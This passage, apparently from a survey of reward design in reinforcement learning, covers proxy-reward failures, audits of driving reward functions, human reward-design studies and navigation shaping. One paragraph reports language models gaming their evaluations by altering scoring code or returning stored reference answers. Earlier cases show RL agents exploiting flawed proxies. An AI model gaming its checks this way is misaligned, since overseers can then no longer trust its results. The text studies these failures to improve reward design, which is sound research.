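One of the traffic proxies replaced commuting time with average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car onto a highway, which slowed the other cars slightly, but larger ones learned to stop it on the ramp. Stopping scored higher because merging slows every car, while a stopped car counts as only one car in the average, even though it never arrives. For example, if 19 cars travel at 25 metres per second and one stands still, their average speed is 23.75. If the last car merges and all 20 slow to 22, the average falls to 22.

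In four of the five cases, true reward dropped sharply at a certain network size, so results from smaller networks would have given little warning. The correlation between the two rewards would also have given little warning, because it was strong in most of the cases.

Greater ability sometimes raised the true reward instead of lowering it. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Agents with larger networks flew better and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints, which raised the score. Some agents, however, found a bug that held the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive indefinitely without firing.

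Network size is only one measure of an agent's ability. Another Riverraid proxy, which penalised jerky movement too little, did no harm as the networks grew, but when the researchers trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell. In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

The researchers designed these proxies to be faulty, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail. The proxies also replaced the true reward, whereas a shaping reward is added to it, and a large enough true reward can outweigh a flawed addition. Some of the losses also depend on what the researchers counted in the true reward. In the epidemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. They lost true reward because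 it included a penalty for the political damage of acting before the public could see the danger.

METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, reported in 2025 that the newest language models were exploiting loopholes in increasingly sophisticated ways while working on software and AI research. Some altered the code that scored their work, and others found a stored reference answer and returned it. This trend is consistent with Pan and colleagues' result, but the newer models also differed from their predecessors in training, so greater capability may not be the cause.

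## Audits of published reward functions and studies of their designers

Case reports don't show how often designers make such errors. Knox and colleagues studied this question in autonomous driving. They gathered every paper they could find on reinforcement learning for driving from leading robotics and machine learning conferences and journals, and added some from respected venues devoted to driving, for a total of 19. They chose ten for closer study, arbitrarily by their own account, and wrote to most of the researchers for missing details. Only one of the ten papers had fully stated its reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode.

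### What the driving papers rewarded

The audit consists of eight checks, most of which need only pencil and paper. Four identify definite faults: shaping with no guarantee of safety, a higher return for an outcome nearly everyone would consider worse, a tolerance for risk that people would not accept, and a loophole that agents learn to exploit. The other four only give grounds for suspicion. They cover outcomes the designer left out or counted twice, tuning by trial and error, and gaps in the task description.

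Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used shaping, since they rewarded a way of driving and not only its results. Two more arguably did, and four did not. Some papers penalised changing lanes, steering in any direction but straight ahead, or having the turn signal on, and one gave a bonus for overtaking. These terms can favour bad driving in some situations. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

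The auditors examined eight of the 13 papers closely. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping left the best policy unchanged. Only two acknowledged using shaping. One of these, on a racing game, also reported that the cars missed the best racing line because the reward kept them in the middle of the track. When a paper doesn't separate the two kinds of reward, readers can't easily tell whether a car drives badly because it learned poorly or because it learned what the reward favoured.

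### A crash halfway or a parked car

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Almost everyone would consider the crash worse. Nine of the ten reward functions allowed the comparison, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher return. The table lists five of the nine, with the auditors' estimates of the undiscounted returns.

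| Task | Penalty for the collision | Return for crashing halfway | Return for staying parked |
|---|---|---|---|
| City route in the CARLA simulator | 0.00002 | 501 | 0 |
| City driving at a set speed | 1 | 599 | 25 |
| Roundabout | 10 | 601.5 | −50 |
| Highway with overtaking | 10 | about 670 | 0 |
| Crossing an intersection | 10 | −10.1 | −1 |

Three of these reward functions have the same collision penalty of 10, but only the one for the intersection ranks the two outcomes correctly. On the highway, the car earns up to 1 point for its speed on every time step, at about 30 steps per second, so about a third of a second of fast driving offsets the collision penalty. The car at the intersection earns nothing for moving and only 1 point for reaching the other side.

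Most of the papers discounted later rewards, but discounting doesn't necessarily reverse the ranking. On the CARLA route, with a discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, the crash still earns about 160 and the parked car earns nothing.

Completing the CARLA route earns 1,003, about twice as much as crashing halfway, so a trained car would not necessarily crash. The danger is that the reward function gives a car that can't yet drive safely no incentive to stay where it is. Also, one of the seven reward functions was for the racing game, where a crash does no real harm.

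### The crash rate at which driving stops paying

A reward function can rank a crash below staying parked and still make reckless driving worthwhile. To measure this, Knox and colleagues calculated an indifference point, the probability p of arriving safely at which setting out and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p · G(arrival) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

At the intersection, a successful crossing has a reward of 0.8, so the break-even probability of success, p, satisfies −1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p), which gives p = 0.835. Driving therefore has a higher expected reward than not driving as long as the car crashes on fewer than about one attempt in six. At that threshold, the car makes about five successful crossings per crash, and because each crossing is only about 20 metres long, it travels about 0.11 kilometres per collision.

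The auditors compared such break-even figures with the rate of police-reported crashes among American drivers aged 16 and 17. They multiplied that rate by 37 to account for the estimated increase in risk when a driver of that age has a blood alcohol level of 0.08% or more. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than this. The strictest, for a car moving through a crowd, broke even at about 1 kilometre per collision, roughly 2,000 times the crash rate estimated for drunk teenagers. The seven that failed the earlier check have no break-even point, since even a car that crashed halfway through every trip would earn more than a parked one.

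To crash as rarely as the drunk teenager, the car at the intersection would have to complete about 100,000 crossings per crash. Each successful crossing earns 1.8 more than waiting, so the collision penalty would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10. One objection is that a car trained with such a penalty would never learn to drive. It would crash often early in training, correctly learn that it isn't good enough to be on the road, and stop moving, so it could no longer improve.

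Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well. Designers can also define the true reward with the full penalty but begin training with a smaller one and raise it as the car improves. The smaller penalty is then explicit, temporary shaping, and the car is training on the true reward by the end. This answers the objection in principle, but the researchers left testing it to future work.

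Writing the true reward is difficult too. For example, rewarding a car for the share of its route that it completes gives the same score to a service that always drops its passengers halfway and one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. The researchers would much rather use the second service. They also suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that designers don't have to invent weights. Some of the prices already exist. In 2020, for instance, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million.

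All eight research teams that described their reward design to the auditors had used trial and error. They wrote a reward, trained a car, watched it drive and adjusted the reward until they were satisfied. Knox and colleagues suspect this is why they found no spectacular loopholes like the circling bicycle, since a designer would notice one and remove it. The audit could not show what else this tuning does to a reward function.

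### Thirty people and four numbers

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched people design rewards. They first surveyed 24 practitioners from companies and universities who had written a reward function in the past year. Twenty-two (92%) had refined their latest reward function by trial and error. Most judged it by watching the trained agent, and only two had used it to score example episodes. Seven had found their agent exploiting a loophole in the reward.

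The researchers then gave 30 other people an hour each to train an agent in Hungry Thirsty, a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. On each of 200 steps, the agent can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. After a drink, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again on each step. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

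Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function consisting of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst:

| | Hungry, thirsty | Hungry, not thirsty | Not hungry, thirsty | Not hungry, not thirsty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task metric used as the reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Participant P25 | −1 | 0.3 | −0.35 | 1 |

Every available algorithm could learn from the first row alone, but 29 of the 30 participants (97%) added shaping. The researchers computed an optimal policy for each submitted reward and counted how often the agent was fed. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards led to the same performance as the task metric, but only 14 did when food and water were as far apart as possible. The other 16 participants (53%) had therefore submitted a reward that failed in at least some layouts, although they knew that the locations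 would vary.

### Ranking states instead of adding up rewards

P25's reasoning shows how this happens. The participant gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, which they considered best, and −1 to being both, which they considered worst. They also decided, in effect, that not being thirsty was better than not being hungry, so they gave 0.3 to being only hungry and −0.35 to being only thirsty. This seems a sensible ranking of the states at a given moment, since an agent has to drink before it can eat. But training maximises the sum of the rewards, and the agent can keep collecting 0.3 by staying beside the water.

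When the food is 9 steps from the water, the optimal policy is to keep drinking and never eat. Suppose the agent has just drunk and sets out for the food. On a lucky trip, it arrives before it gets thirsty, eats ten times and walks back thirsty. It earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 on the way there, 10 at the food and about −9 on the way back, or about 3.7 in 28 steps. If it stays at the water and keeps drinking, it is thirsty on at most about one step in ten, so it averages at least 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.17 per step, or 4.8 over 28 steps. Most trips are less lucky than this one, because the agent has a 61% chance of becoming thirsty before it reaches the food.

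The result depends on the layout, however. With the food only 3 steps away, a similar trip earns 7.9 in 16 steps, while drinking earns at most 4.8. A participant who tested such a reward with food and water close together might see the agent eat and conclude that the reward was sound.

Twenty-five of the 30 participants (83%) described judging how good each state was, and only about 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. Booth and colleagues consider this way of thinking the main cause of the invalid rewards. Participant P23 warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, yet also wrote a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state and failed when the food was far away.

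Potential-based shaping would have prevented this mistake. If P25 had used the same numbers as potentials, the agent would have gained a reward when it quenched its thirst and lost that reward when it became thirsty again, and waiting at the water would have earned almost nothing.

### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

Trial and error can also produce a reward that works well only with the algorithm the designer used. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data but predicts new data badly. They first looked for it without human participants. They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, ranked the rewards by how well the agents did, then changed one setting and ranked them again.

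A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. When the discount factor changed from 0.99 to 0.8, the correlation was 0.07. This is partly because the discount factor affects which policy scores highest under a reward, so some of these rewards may have specified a different task after the change. The learning rate affects only how the agent learns, but when it changed from 0.25 to 0.05, the correlation was still just 0.11. Of the 107 rewards that the study's participants wrote, the best for both PPO and A2C, another standard algorithm, was the task metric with no shaping.

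The researchers retrained agents on every reward that each participant had tried, using three standard algorithms. They counted a participant's final choice as overfitted if, with any one of the algorithms, an earlier attempt kept the agent fed for at least 20,000 more of the million training steps, a difference of 2 percentage points. Of the 22 eligible participants, who had tried more than one reward and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layout, 15 (68%) had overfitted by this measure. One of them, P20, discarded a reward that kept an agent fed for 138,092 steps with DDQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, and submitted one that kept it fed for 1,031.

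The 68% is probably too high. Each final choice was compared with several earlier attempts under three algorithms, so it had many chances to do worse than one of them. The test also didn't account for which algorithm the participant had chosen, so it can't distinguish a reward that suited only that algorithm from one that was worse overall. When the researchers averaged performance over the three algorithms instead, 11 of 24 participants (46%) had passed over a clearly better reward.

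### How much expertise shaping requires

The study wasn't designed to test whether shaping requires expert knowledge. It had no group of novices, so it can't show whether training in reinforcement learning reduces mistakes. Booth and colleagues call their participants experts, and all 30 had used reinforcement learning in research or passed a class that covered it in depth, but 29 were students, seven of them undergraduates. The study also covers a single small task and one hour of work, and people who design rewards for a living usually have longer.

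The study shows that some training is not enough to prevent basic errors, even when designers have only four numbers to choose. The driving audit suggests the same is true of published researchers, who had far more time. In both cases, the designers often failed to add up the rewards for a few plausible courses of action, which takes some arithmetic but little expertise. Detailed knowledge of the task was not the problem. Everyone knows that a crash is worse than a parked car, and the rules of Hungry Thirsty fit on half a page.

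### Treating the written reward as evidence

One way to help designers is to treat the reward functions they write as evidence of what they want, rather than as literal statements of it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) do this in *Inverse Reward Design*, where the evidence comes from the environments that the designer had in mind. In their example, a designer tests a robot on dirt and grass and never considers lava. The written reward has no penalty for lava, but a reward with a heavy penalty would have produced the same behaviour in every test, so the tests don't show how the designer feels about lava.

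The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward the better the resulting behaviour serves the true goal in the test environment:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour)

The number β represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. Rewards that differ only in their treatment of lava fit the evidence equally well, so the robot remains uncertain about lava and, if it plans cautiously, goes around it. In simulated grids, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that such robots did substantially better than robots that treated the written reward as the true one. Hungry Thirsty provides some support for the underlying assumption, since at least 11 of the 30 participants wrote rewards that worked with food and water close together but failed with them far apart.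 But a cautious robot may also avoid unfamiliar things that are harmless, and the method doesn't identify which ones are.

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) use the same uncertainty to get more information from the designer before the robot is deployed. Their program searches for the test environment where the designer's next revision would reveal the most about the true reward. The designer adjusts the reward to work there, and the program searches again. In a simplified driving task with six weighted reward terms, simulated designers reached good rewards sooner with these environments than with random ones or the most crowded roads.

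Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' institution then tried the method. The rewards they designed with it led to fewer violations, such as collisions and leaving the road, than those they designed with the other two ways of choosing tests. Some of the most useful tests looked easy, and in several the car broke none of the seven rules the researchers had set but narrowly missed another vehicle. The search takes a lot of computation, however, because the program has to plan a route for every candidate reward in every candidate environment. He and Dragan note that replacing this planning with full reinforcement learning runs would be intractable.

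### A score for agreement with human judgement

A cheaper aid needs no training runs. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, ask a person to compare pairs of outcomes, then check how often the reward function ranks them the same way. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is

(P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

where P is the number of pairs on which the two agree and Q the number on which they disagree. X counts pairs that tie only under the reward function, and Y those that tie only in the person's judgement. The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. In continuing tasks, potential-based shaping can't change it as long as the outcomes in each pair start from the same situation.

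The researchers give the example of a car that earns 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that arrives safely 90% of the time and crashes otherwise has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably prefer the parked car. The four options (a safe trip, staying parked, a crash and the 90% policy) form six pairs. The person and the reward function agree on five and disagree on one, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The score counts every disagreement equally, which is a weakness here because the only disagreement is about whether a dangerous car should be on the road.

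Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose the better of two finished rewards for Hungry Thirsty, with and without a score showing how well each reward agreed with an "expert" ranking. Participants chose the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time without the score and 93% with it. Adding a chart of the disagreements raised this to 95%. Participants also found the task less demanding with the score. But the "expert" ranking came from the task metric itself, so it contained no human errors, and choosing between two finished rewards is much easier than writing one.

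The follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), was closer to real design work. Eleven practitioners with advanced degrees set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to touch down on a pad. This time a person had judged the example landings. Six participants saw the score after every change. The other five saw only the returns for each pair of landings and could work out the agreement themselves.

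Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with the score and 20% of the time in the group without it. With so few people, one participant can change these averages considerably. The standard error for the five people without the score is 20 percentage points, which is what one complete success and four complete failures would produce. Participants could not train agents during the session, so both groups lacked the feedback that designers normally rely on.

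Even with the score, the participants' rewards did much worse than the task's default reward, which led agents to land on the pad every time. The score also saved little labour, since participants who had it adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those without it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore had a program fit the weights to the same expert's 148 judgements, and agents trained with the resulting rewards landed successfully 70% of the time.

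## Navigation: why local rewards mislead

If a robot has to reach a given point, the obvious shaping reward is for reducing its straight-line distance to that point. The designer needs no map to write this reward, because the robot can compute it from its own position and the goal's. Such rewards are local, meaning that they depend only on the robot's immediate surroundings and its straight-line distance to the goal. They work well in open space but mislead the robot wherever it must first move away from the goal to reach it.

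### A dead end in numbers

Suppose a robot stands in a dead end at (0, 0), with a wall directly in front of it and the goal behind the wall at (0, 2), where coordinates are in metres. To reach the goal, the robot has to go 3 m back, 2 m sideways, 5 m forward past the wall and 2 m sideways to the goal, 12 m in total. Each metre takes one time step, the reward for a step is the reduction in straight-line distance to the goal, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

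The first three metres cost the robot 1 each. The two sideways metres cost another 0.10 and 0.29, and leave it 5.39 m from the goal. The last seven metres earn all of this back and 2 more, so without discounting the detour totals +2. With discounting, the early losses count almost in full and the later gains count for much less:

−2.97 + 2.38 = −0.59

Standing still gives a return of 0, which is higher than the detour's. A bonus B for reaching the goal would arrive on the twelfth step and add 0.9¹¹B, or about 0.31B, to the detour's return. The detour is therefore better only if B is more than about 1.9.

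A discount factor of 0.9 per metre is less extreme than it may look, because a robot that takes ten steps per metre with γ = 0.99 per step discounts about as heavily. With γ = 0.99 per metre, the detour would earn 1.63 and be the better route even without a bonus.

The table compares this reward with three alternatives, again with γ = 0.9 and no reward for arriving. Path length is the length of the shortest route the robot can take.

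| Reward | First metre back | One step of waiting | Whole detour | Waiting forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in straight-line distance | −1 | 0 | −0.59 | 0 |
| Potential from straight-line distance | −0.7 | 0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reduction in path length | 1 | 0 | 7.18 | 0 |
| Potential from path length | 2.1 | 1.2 | 12 | 12 |

If the potential is minus the straight-line distance, the detour and waiting earn the same, as the invariance theorem implies, so any positive reward for arriving makes the detour optimal. But the first metre back earns 0.9 less than waiting. The detour's running total stays below that of waiting until the tenth metre, where the two are equal, and moves ahead only on the eleventh. An agent that explores at random will back up a metre or two many times before it gets that far, and each time its immediate reward will be lower than if it had waited.

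Straight-line distance can mislead a robot even when no wall is in the way. *Towards Safe Maneuvering of Double-Ackermann-Steering Robots with a Soft Actor-Critic Framework* (2025) covers vehicles that often have to drive away from a target to line up with it, as a car does when parking. The paper rejects a reward based on straight-line distance because it would penalise these manoeuvres. It instead uses a sparse reward and relabels the goals of failed attempts, as in *Hindsight Experience Replay*.

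### The same trap in potential fields

Robot designers knew about this problem long before they used reinforcement learning for navigation. In an artificial potential field, the goal attracts the robot, each obstacle repels it, and the robot moves in the direction of the combined force. In the dead end, the robot stops where the pull of the goal and the push of the wall cancel. This point is a local minimum, where the potential is lower than at every nearby position but higher than at the goal. *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation* (Koren and Borenstein, 1991) argues from a mathematical analysis that the method's main shortcomings are inherent in its principle, which would mean that better tuning cannot remove them.

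A robot that follows a potential field always moves toward lower potential. A reinforcement learning agent can learn to move toward higher potential first, but only if it discovers during training that the detour leads to more reward. *Local-Minimum Escaper* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still describes local minima as a challenging case for robots that learn to navigate without a map.

Their solution uses a hand-written program instead of an added shaping reward. The program treats laser readings as a single obstacle if they are too close together for the robot to pass between them. When such an obstacle blocks the way, the program favours intermediate targets near the edge closer to the direction of the goal. It also marks down targets that would take the robot back through its last eight positions, so that the robot doesn't immediately return to the trap.

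### Measuring distance along the path

The lower half of the table shows the usual way to change the reward itself, which is to base it on the length of the shortest path to the goal. From the dead end, this path is 12 m long, and each metre travelled along it reduces the remaining length by a metre, so the first metre back now earns more than waiting. Path length has no local minimum except the goal, because from any other position with a route to the goal, some move shortens the route.

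Savva, Kadian and colleagues (2019), in *Habitat*, used this reward in a simulator built from scans of real buildings. The agent receives the goal's position relative to its own and has up to 500 actions to stop within 0.2 m of it, in a building it has never seen. Its reward at each step during training is

r = d(before) − d(after) − 0.01

where d is the path length to the goal, and reaching the goal adds 10.

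The researchers also tested a simple program that only turns towards the goal and moves forward. It succeeded in 23% of episodes in one collection of buildings and 12% in another, while agents trained with the path-length reward and a depth camera succeeded in 89% and 69%. The simple program did poorly partly because the researchers had discarded many easy episodes. They measured difficulty by dividing the path length by the straight-line distance, which gives 6 for the dead end above. In one collection, they cut the share of episodes with a ratio below 1.1 from 37% to 10%.

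*DD-PPO* (Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues, 2019) trained agents on the same task with nearly the same reward for 2.5 billion steps, which took 64 graphics processors just under three days. In unfamiliar buildings and without a map, the best agents failed about once in 1,000 episodes, and their routes were within 3% of the efficiency of the shortest ones. The researchers suspect that the agents had learned regularities in the floor plans of homes and offices.

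Computing the path-length reward requires a complete map of every training building. Jain, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *GridToPix*, point out that progress rewards generally require such privileged access to the environment. They also tested agents without a progress reward on the Habitat task, using a score from 0 to 100 that combines success with route efficiency. After 50 million training steps, agents with the path-length term scored 55, and agents without it scored 0. *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (2025) likewise reports that its agent failed completely when the designers removed this term. Both results compare path length with no progress reward, so they don't show how well a straight-line reward would have worked.

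Jain and colleagues then trained agents without the progress reward on a simplified overhead view of the same buildings. Camera-equipped agents that learned to imitate them scored 64, better than agents trained directly with the path-length reward. However, the overhead view marks walls and free space around the agent, so this method also depends on map information during training.

A designer who has a map can also plan the route in advance. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) does this for a mobile robot, using a potential that rises as the robot progresses along the planned path. *Think before Go* (2026) notes that even with an accurate path length, an agent in an ambiguous corridor can still waste movement by turning left and right or retracing its steps, because the small gains and losses in path length largely cancel out.

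### Straight-line and path distance in the same task

Many experiments that favour path distance change the form of the reward along with the distance, so it is hard to tell which change helped. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* separates the two by using exact potential-based shaping with both distances. Its agents learned with PPO on a 9 by 9 grid, where a line of lava with a single gap separated the start from the goal. The agents had no memory and saw only a 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 square of cells in front of them. The researchers fixed the main comparisons and statistical tests beforehand, and made ten runs of 3 million steps for each combination of reward and view.

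In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the larger view and the second for the smaller one.

| Shaping | Average success over training | Final success | Runs that never learned | Early episodes ending in lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% / 44% | 76% / 71% | 1 / 2 | 23% / 19% |
| Straight-line potential | 45% / 45% | 61% / 71% | 3 / 1 | 53% / 58% |
| Path-length potential | 84% / 79% | 93% / 89% | 0 / 0 | 29% / 43% |

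The path-length potential beat the straight-line one with both views. Its advantage over no shaping was clear with the smaller view (p = 0.007) but only just significant with the larger one (p = 0.0499). The straight-line potential gave no detectable benefit on this task and led to far more deaths early in training. The unshaped agents mainly struggled to find the gap. Of their attempts that ran out of time, 88% ended without crossing the lava line. The path-length potential leads an agent directly to the gap.

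On an easier grid with a wall instead of lava, agents already learned well without shaping, and adding it could make learning worse. With the smaller view, all ten unshaped runs learned, but three of the ten runs with the path-length potential never did. The failed agents went round in loops until time ran out, collecting about 2.5 to 2.8 in undiscounted reward, compared with 2.1 for an episode that reached the goal. The researchers suspected that small positive shaping rewards for standing still had caused this, so they shifted the potential so that standing still earned a small penalty. Two of ten runs still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

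They also tried a bonus that rewarded each reduction in straight-line distance but did not penalise moving away, the same flaw that sent the simulated bicycle round in circles. None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned either task.

In the work the paper reviews, the largest difference in results between straight-line and path distance comes from a 2026 drone experiment by Zhang, Lei and colleagues. At 9 metres per second, the drone never succeeded when its reward used straight-line distance, but succeeded in 43.75% of flights when it used path distance. The reward was not exactly potential-based, so the result is weaker evidence about the effect of distance alone.

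*Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) compares direct and potential-based rewards while varying the size of the shaping reward, and finds that performance depends much less on this size with the potential-based form. Jeon and colleagues found the same for their running robot.

### A map the robot draws itself

A robot can build a map as it moves instead of relying on one prepared in advance. *ScanDreamer* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does this with a simulated drone that has a forward-facing depth camera. The drone records the obstacles it has seen and computes the path length to the goal on this partial map, treating unseen areas as passable. When the camera shows that a wall blocks the route, the path length jumps and the drone receives a penalty. Flying into a dead end and back out therefore gives no net reward.

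The researchers started from an existing agent, AirDreamer, which receives a reward for straight-line progress. In 53% of the flights that timed out, it had covered more than a fifth of the straight-line distance to the goal but less than a fifth of the distance along the path. Changing only the reward, by replacing straight-line distance with path length from the drone's own map, lowered success over 1,560 test flights from 59.6% to 51.6%, averaged over three training runs. When the agent could also see the map and use it to practise in a learned simulation of its flights, success rose to 90.3%. The full system, which also discourages flying in directions the camera can't see, reached 96.3%.

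Gao and colleagues suggest that the networks need the map as an input when they train on the new reward, because otherwise a newly discovered wall changes the reward in a way that their inputs don't reflect. Wijmans and colleagues' agents did well without a map as input, but their reward came from the true map, which didn't change during an episode, and they trained for about 3,000 times as many steps.

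Memory also matters whatever the reward is, because a robot that forgets a dead end as soon as it leaves may go straight back in. Gao and colleagues tested a conventional route planner on ten kinds of difficult layout. When the planner kept only the last 3.2 seconds of observations, it solved at most 49% of the scenes in each kind. When it kept everything it had scanned, it solved every scene.

### Two attempts that push each other away

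Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, found a way to keep using straight-line distance in the reward without a map. In their basic reward, the agent receives 1 at the end of an attempt if it reached the goal, and otherwise minus the remaining distance. Reaching the goal is therefore always the best outcome, but the agent can still get stuck in behaviour that any small change would make worse.

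To dislodge it, the researchers run two attempts from the same start towards the same goal, and treat the place where each one ends as an "anti-goal" for the other. An attempt that fails receives

min(0, distance to the anti-goal − distance to the goal)

Suppose the first attempt in the dead end finishes where it started. The table shows the second attempt's reward for stopping at different points along the detour.

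| Where the second attempt stops | Basic reward | Reward with the anti-goal |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | −2 | −2 |
| After 3 m, at the back | −5 | −2 |
| After 5 m | −5.39 | −1.78 |
| After 7 m | −3.61 | −1.37 |
| After 9 m | −2.24 | 0 |
| At the goal | 1 | 1 |

Backing up no longer lowers the robot's reward, because each metre away from the goal is also a metre away from the anti-goal. Once the robot turns the corner, its reward starts to rise. The method also excludes the attempt that ended closer to the goal from training, unless that attempt succeeded or the two attempts ended near each other. Without this exclusion, the agent would keep learning from attempts that ended in the trap.

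Trott and colleagues trained an agent five times with each method to move a point through a maze. With the basic distance reward, the agent never reached the goal, but with paired attempts it learned to reach it in all five runs. It succeeded in one run with a sparse reward and relabelled goals, and in one with a bonus for surprising experiences. Five runs per method is few, but if the distance reward and paired attempts were equally good, a split of none against five would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The distance reward also failed in a U-shaped maze with a simulated four-legged robot, while the robot trained with paired attempts found the way out.

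In the longest U-shaped mazes, almost every point on the way out is further from the goal than the trap is, and the method's success depended on carefully choosing how close together two attempts must end for both to count. The designer must also be able to restart the agent from the same place with the same goal, which is easy in a simulator but laborious with a real robot.

The researchers found the same kind of trap in a task where the agent had to reproduce a picture by switching the cells of a grid on or off, which never requires moving away from the goal. Early in training, random switches mostly increased the number of wrong cells, so agents trained on the distance between the grid and the picture learned not to switch anything. Training with paired attempts solved this task as well.

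### A search for better weights

In *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018) kept a local reward, a weighted sum of six terms, and had a program search for the weights. Their wheeled robot had a 220-degree laser scanner and no map, and its true objective was only to reach a point 5 to 10 m away. The researchers expected it to get round a corner, but not to find its way through a maze of hallways.

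| Term | Value at each step | Weight found |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 | −0.446 |
| Goal distance | Minus the straight-line distance to the goal | 0.333 |
| Collision | 1 in a collision, otherwise 0 | −0.120 |
| Turning | Minus the turning speed | 0.153 |
| Clearance | Distance to the nearest obstacle | 0.671 |
| Goal | 1 on arrival, otherwise 0 | 16.081 |

Few designers would choose these numbers by hand. The penalty for a collision is only about a quarter of the penalty for a single time step. The clearance term probably does more than the collision penalty to keep the robot off the walls, since each metre of free space around the robot adds 0.671 to the reward at every step.

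The search ran 1,000 trials, training up to 100 agents at a time for 5 million steps each. The first agents had random reward weights. As trials finished, an optimisation program used their results to propose new weights. At the end, the search kept the weights whose policy did best at the true objective. A second search then fixed the reward and chose the sizes of the neural networks' layers in the same way, but judged each agent by the reward from the first search. The researchers trained the agents in a simulated area of 23 by 18 m and tested the policies in three much larger simulated buildings.

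They compared the result with a policy trained with the same algorithm but hand-chosen settings. On the training task, the search raised the score from 0.54 to 0.90, but in the new buildings the success rate rose only from 86.5% to 89%. With 100 test runs in each of the three buildings, a difference of 2.5 points could easily be due to chance. The test episodes were also longer than those in training, which may have given the hand-tuned robot time to finish routes it would otherwise have failed.

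The hand-tuned policy took longer routes. It alternated between driving forwards and backwards, so the robot twirled towards the goal. This was slow, and also risky because the scanner could not detect obstacles behind the robot. The policy found by the search drove smoothly forwards, so the success rate alone would understate the improvement.

The search helped more with a second task, in which the robot follows a path that a planner has drawn on a map. Success in the new buildings rose from 88.3% to 98.7%, a difference too large to attribute to chance in the test runs. The reward had terms for time, distance to the next waypoint, collisions, and coming too close to obstacles. This time the search set the collision penalty at 34, compared with about 0.9 for each metre from the next waypoint.

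Some of this gain came from the waypoints. When the researchers tuned the robot by hand, it was very sensitive to how far apart the waypoints were and how close it had to come to each one. It learned to follow paths well only after they included both settings in the search, which gave a spacing of 1.82 m and a radius of 0.37 m. Path following also avoids most of the dead-end problem, because the planner has already routed the path around the walls and the next waypoint is usually close and in plain view.

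The gains are not due to the reward alone, since the search also tuned the network sizes. In the path-following task, the best agent after the reward search still lost some of what it had learned as training continued, but the best agent after the network search did not. Chiang and colleagues did not test every combination of old and new reward weights and networks in the new buildings, so it is unknown how much each contributed there.

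On a real robot, the path-following policy completed an 80-metre route three times without a collision. The policy for reaching a point learned to move away from the goal to get round small obstacles, apparently because following a wall usually led to the goal eventually. But it still could not escape large dead ends, for example when it had to go from one room to another. Better weights might not have fixed this, because the policy received only the last three sets of observations, which covered less than a second.

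Training the 1,000 agents took 12 days, which the researchers considered worthwhile for a policy they could reuse in new buildings. For longer journeys, *Long-Range Indoor Navigation with PRM-RL* (Francis, Faust and colleagues, 2019) combines a learned local policy with a planner that uses a map. The planner chooses a series of nearby points, and the policy only has to drive from one to the next.

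## Learning shaping terms automatically: methods and computing cost

Methods for learning shaping terms automatically search a family of shaping rewards for the one whose trained policy does best at the task. Chiang and colleagues' 12-day search for a navigation reward is one example. Some methods train a separate policy for each candidate reward and compare the results. Others adjust the reward while a single policy is learning, which takes far fewer training runs but relies on approximations.

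### One optimisation inside another

Let w stand for the adjustable parts of a shaping reward, such as the weights of its terms, and θ for the numbers that define the policy. Training on R + F(w) produces a policy θ*(w), and J is that policy's score on the task metric. The problem is then

maximise J(θ*(w)) over w, where θ*(w) is the result of training on R + F(w)

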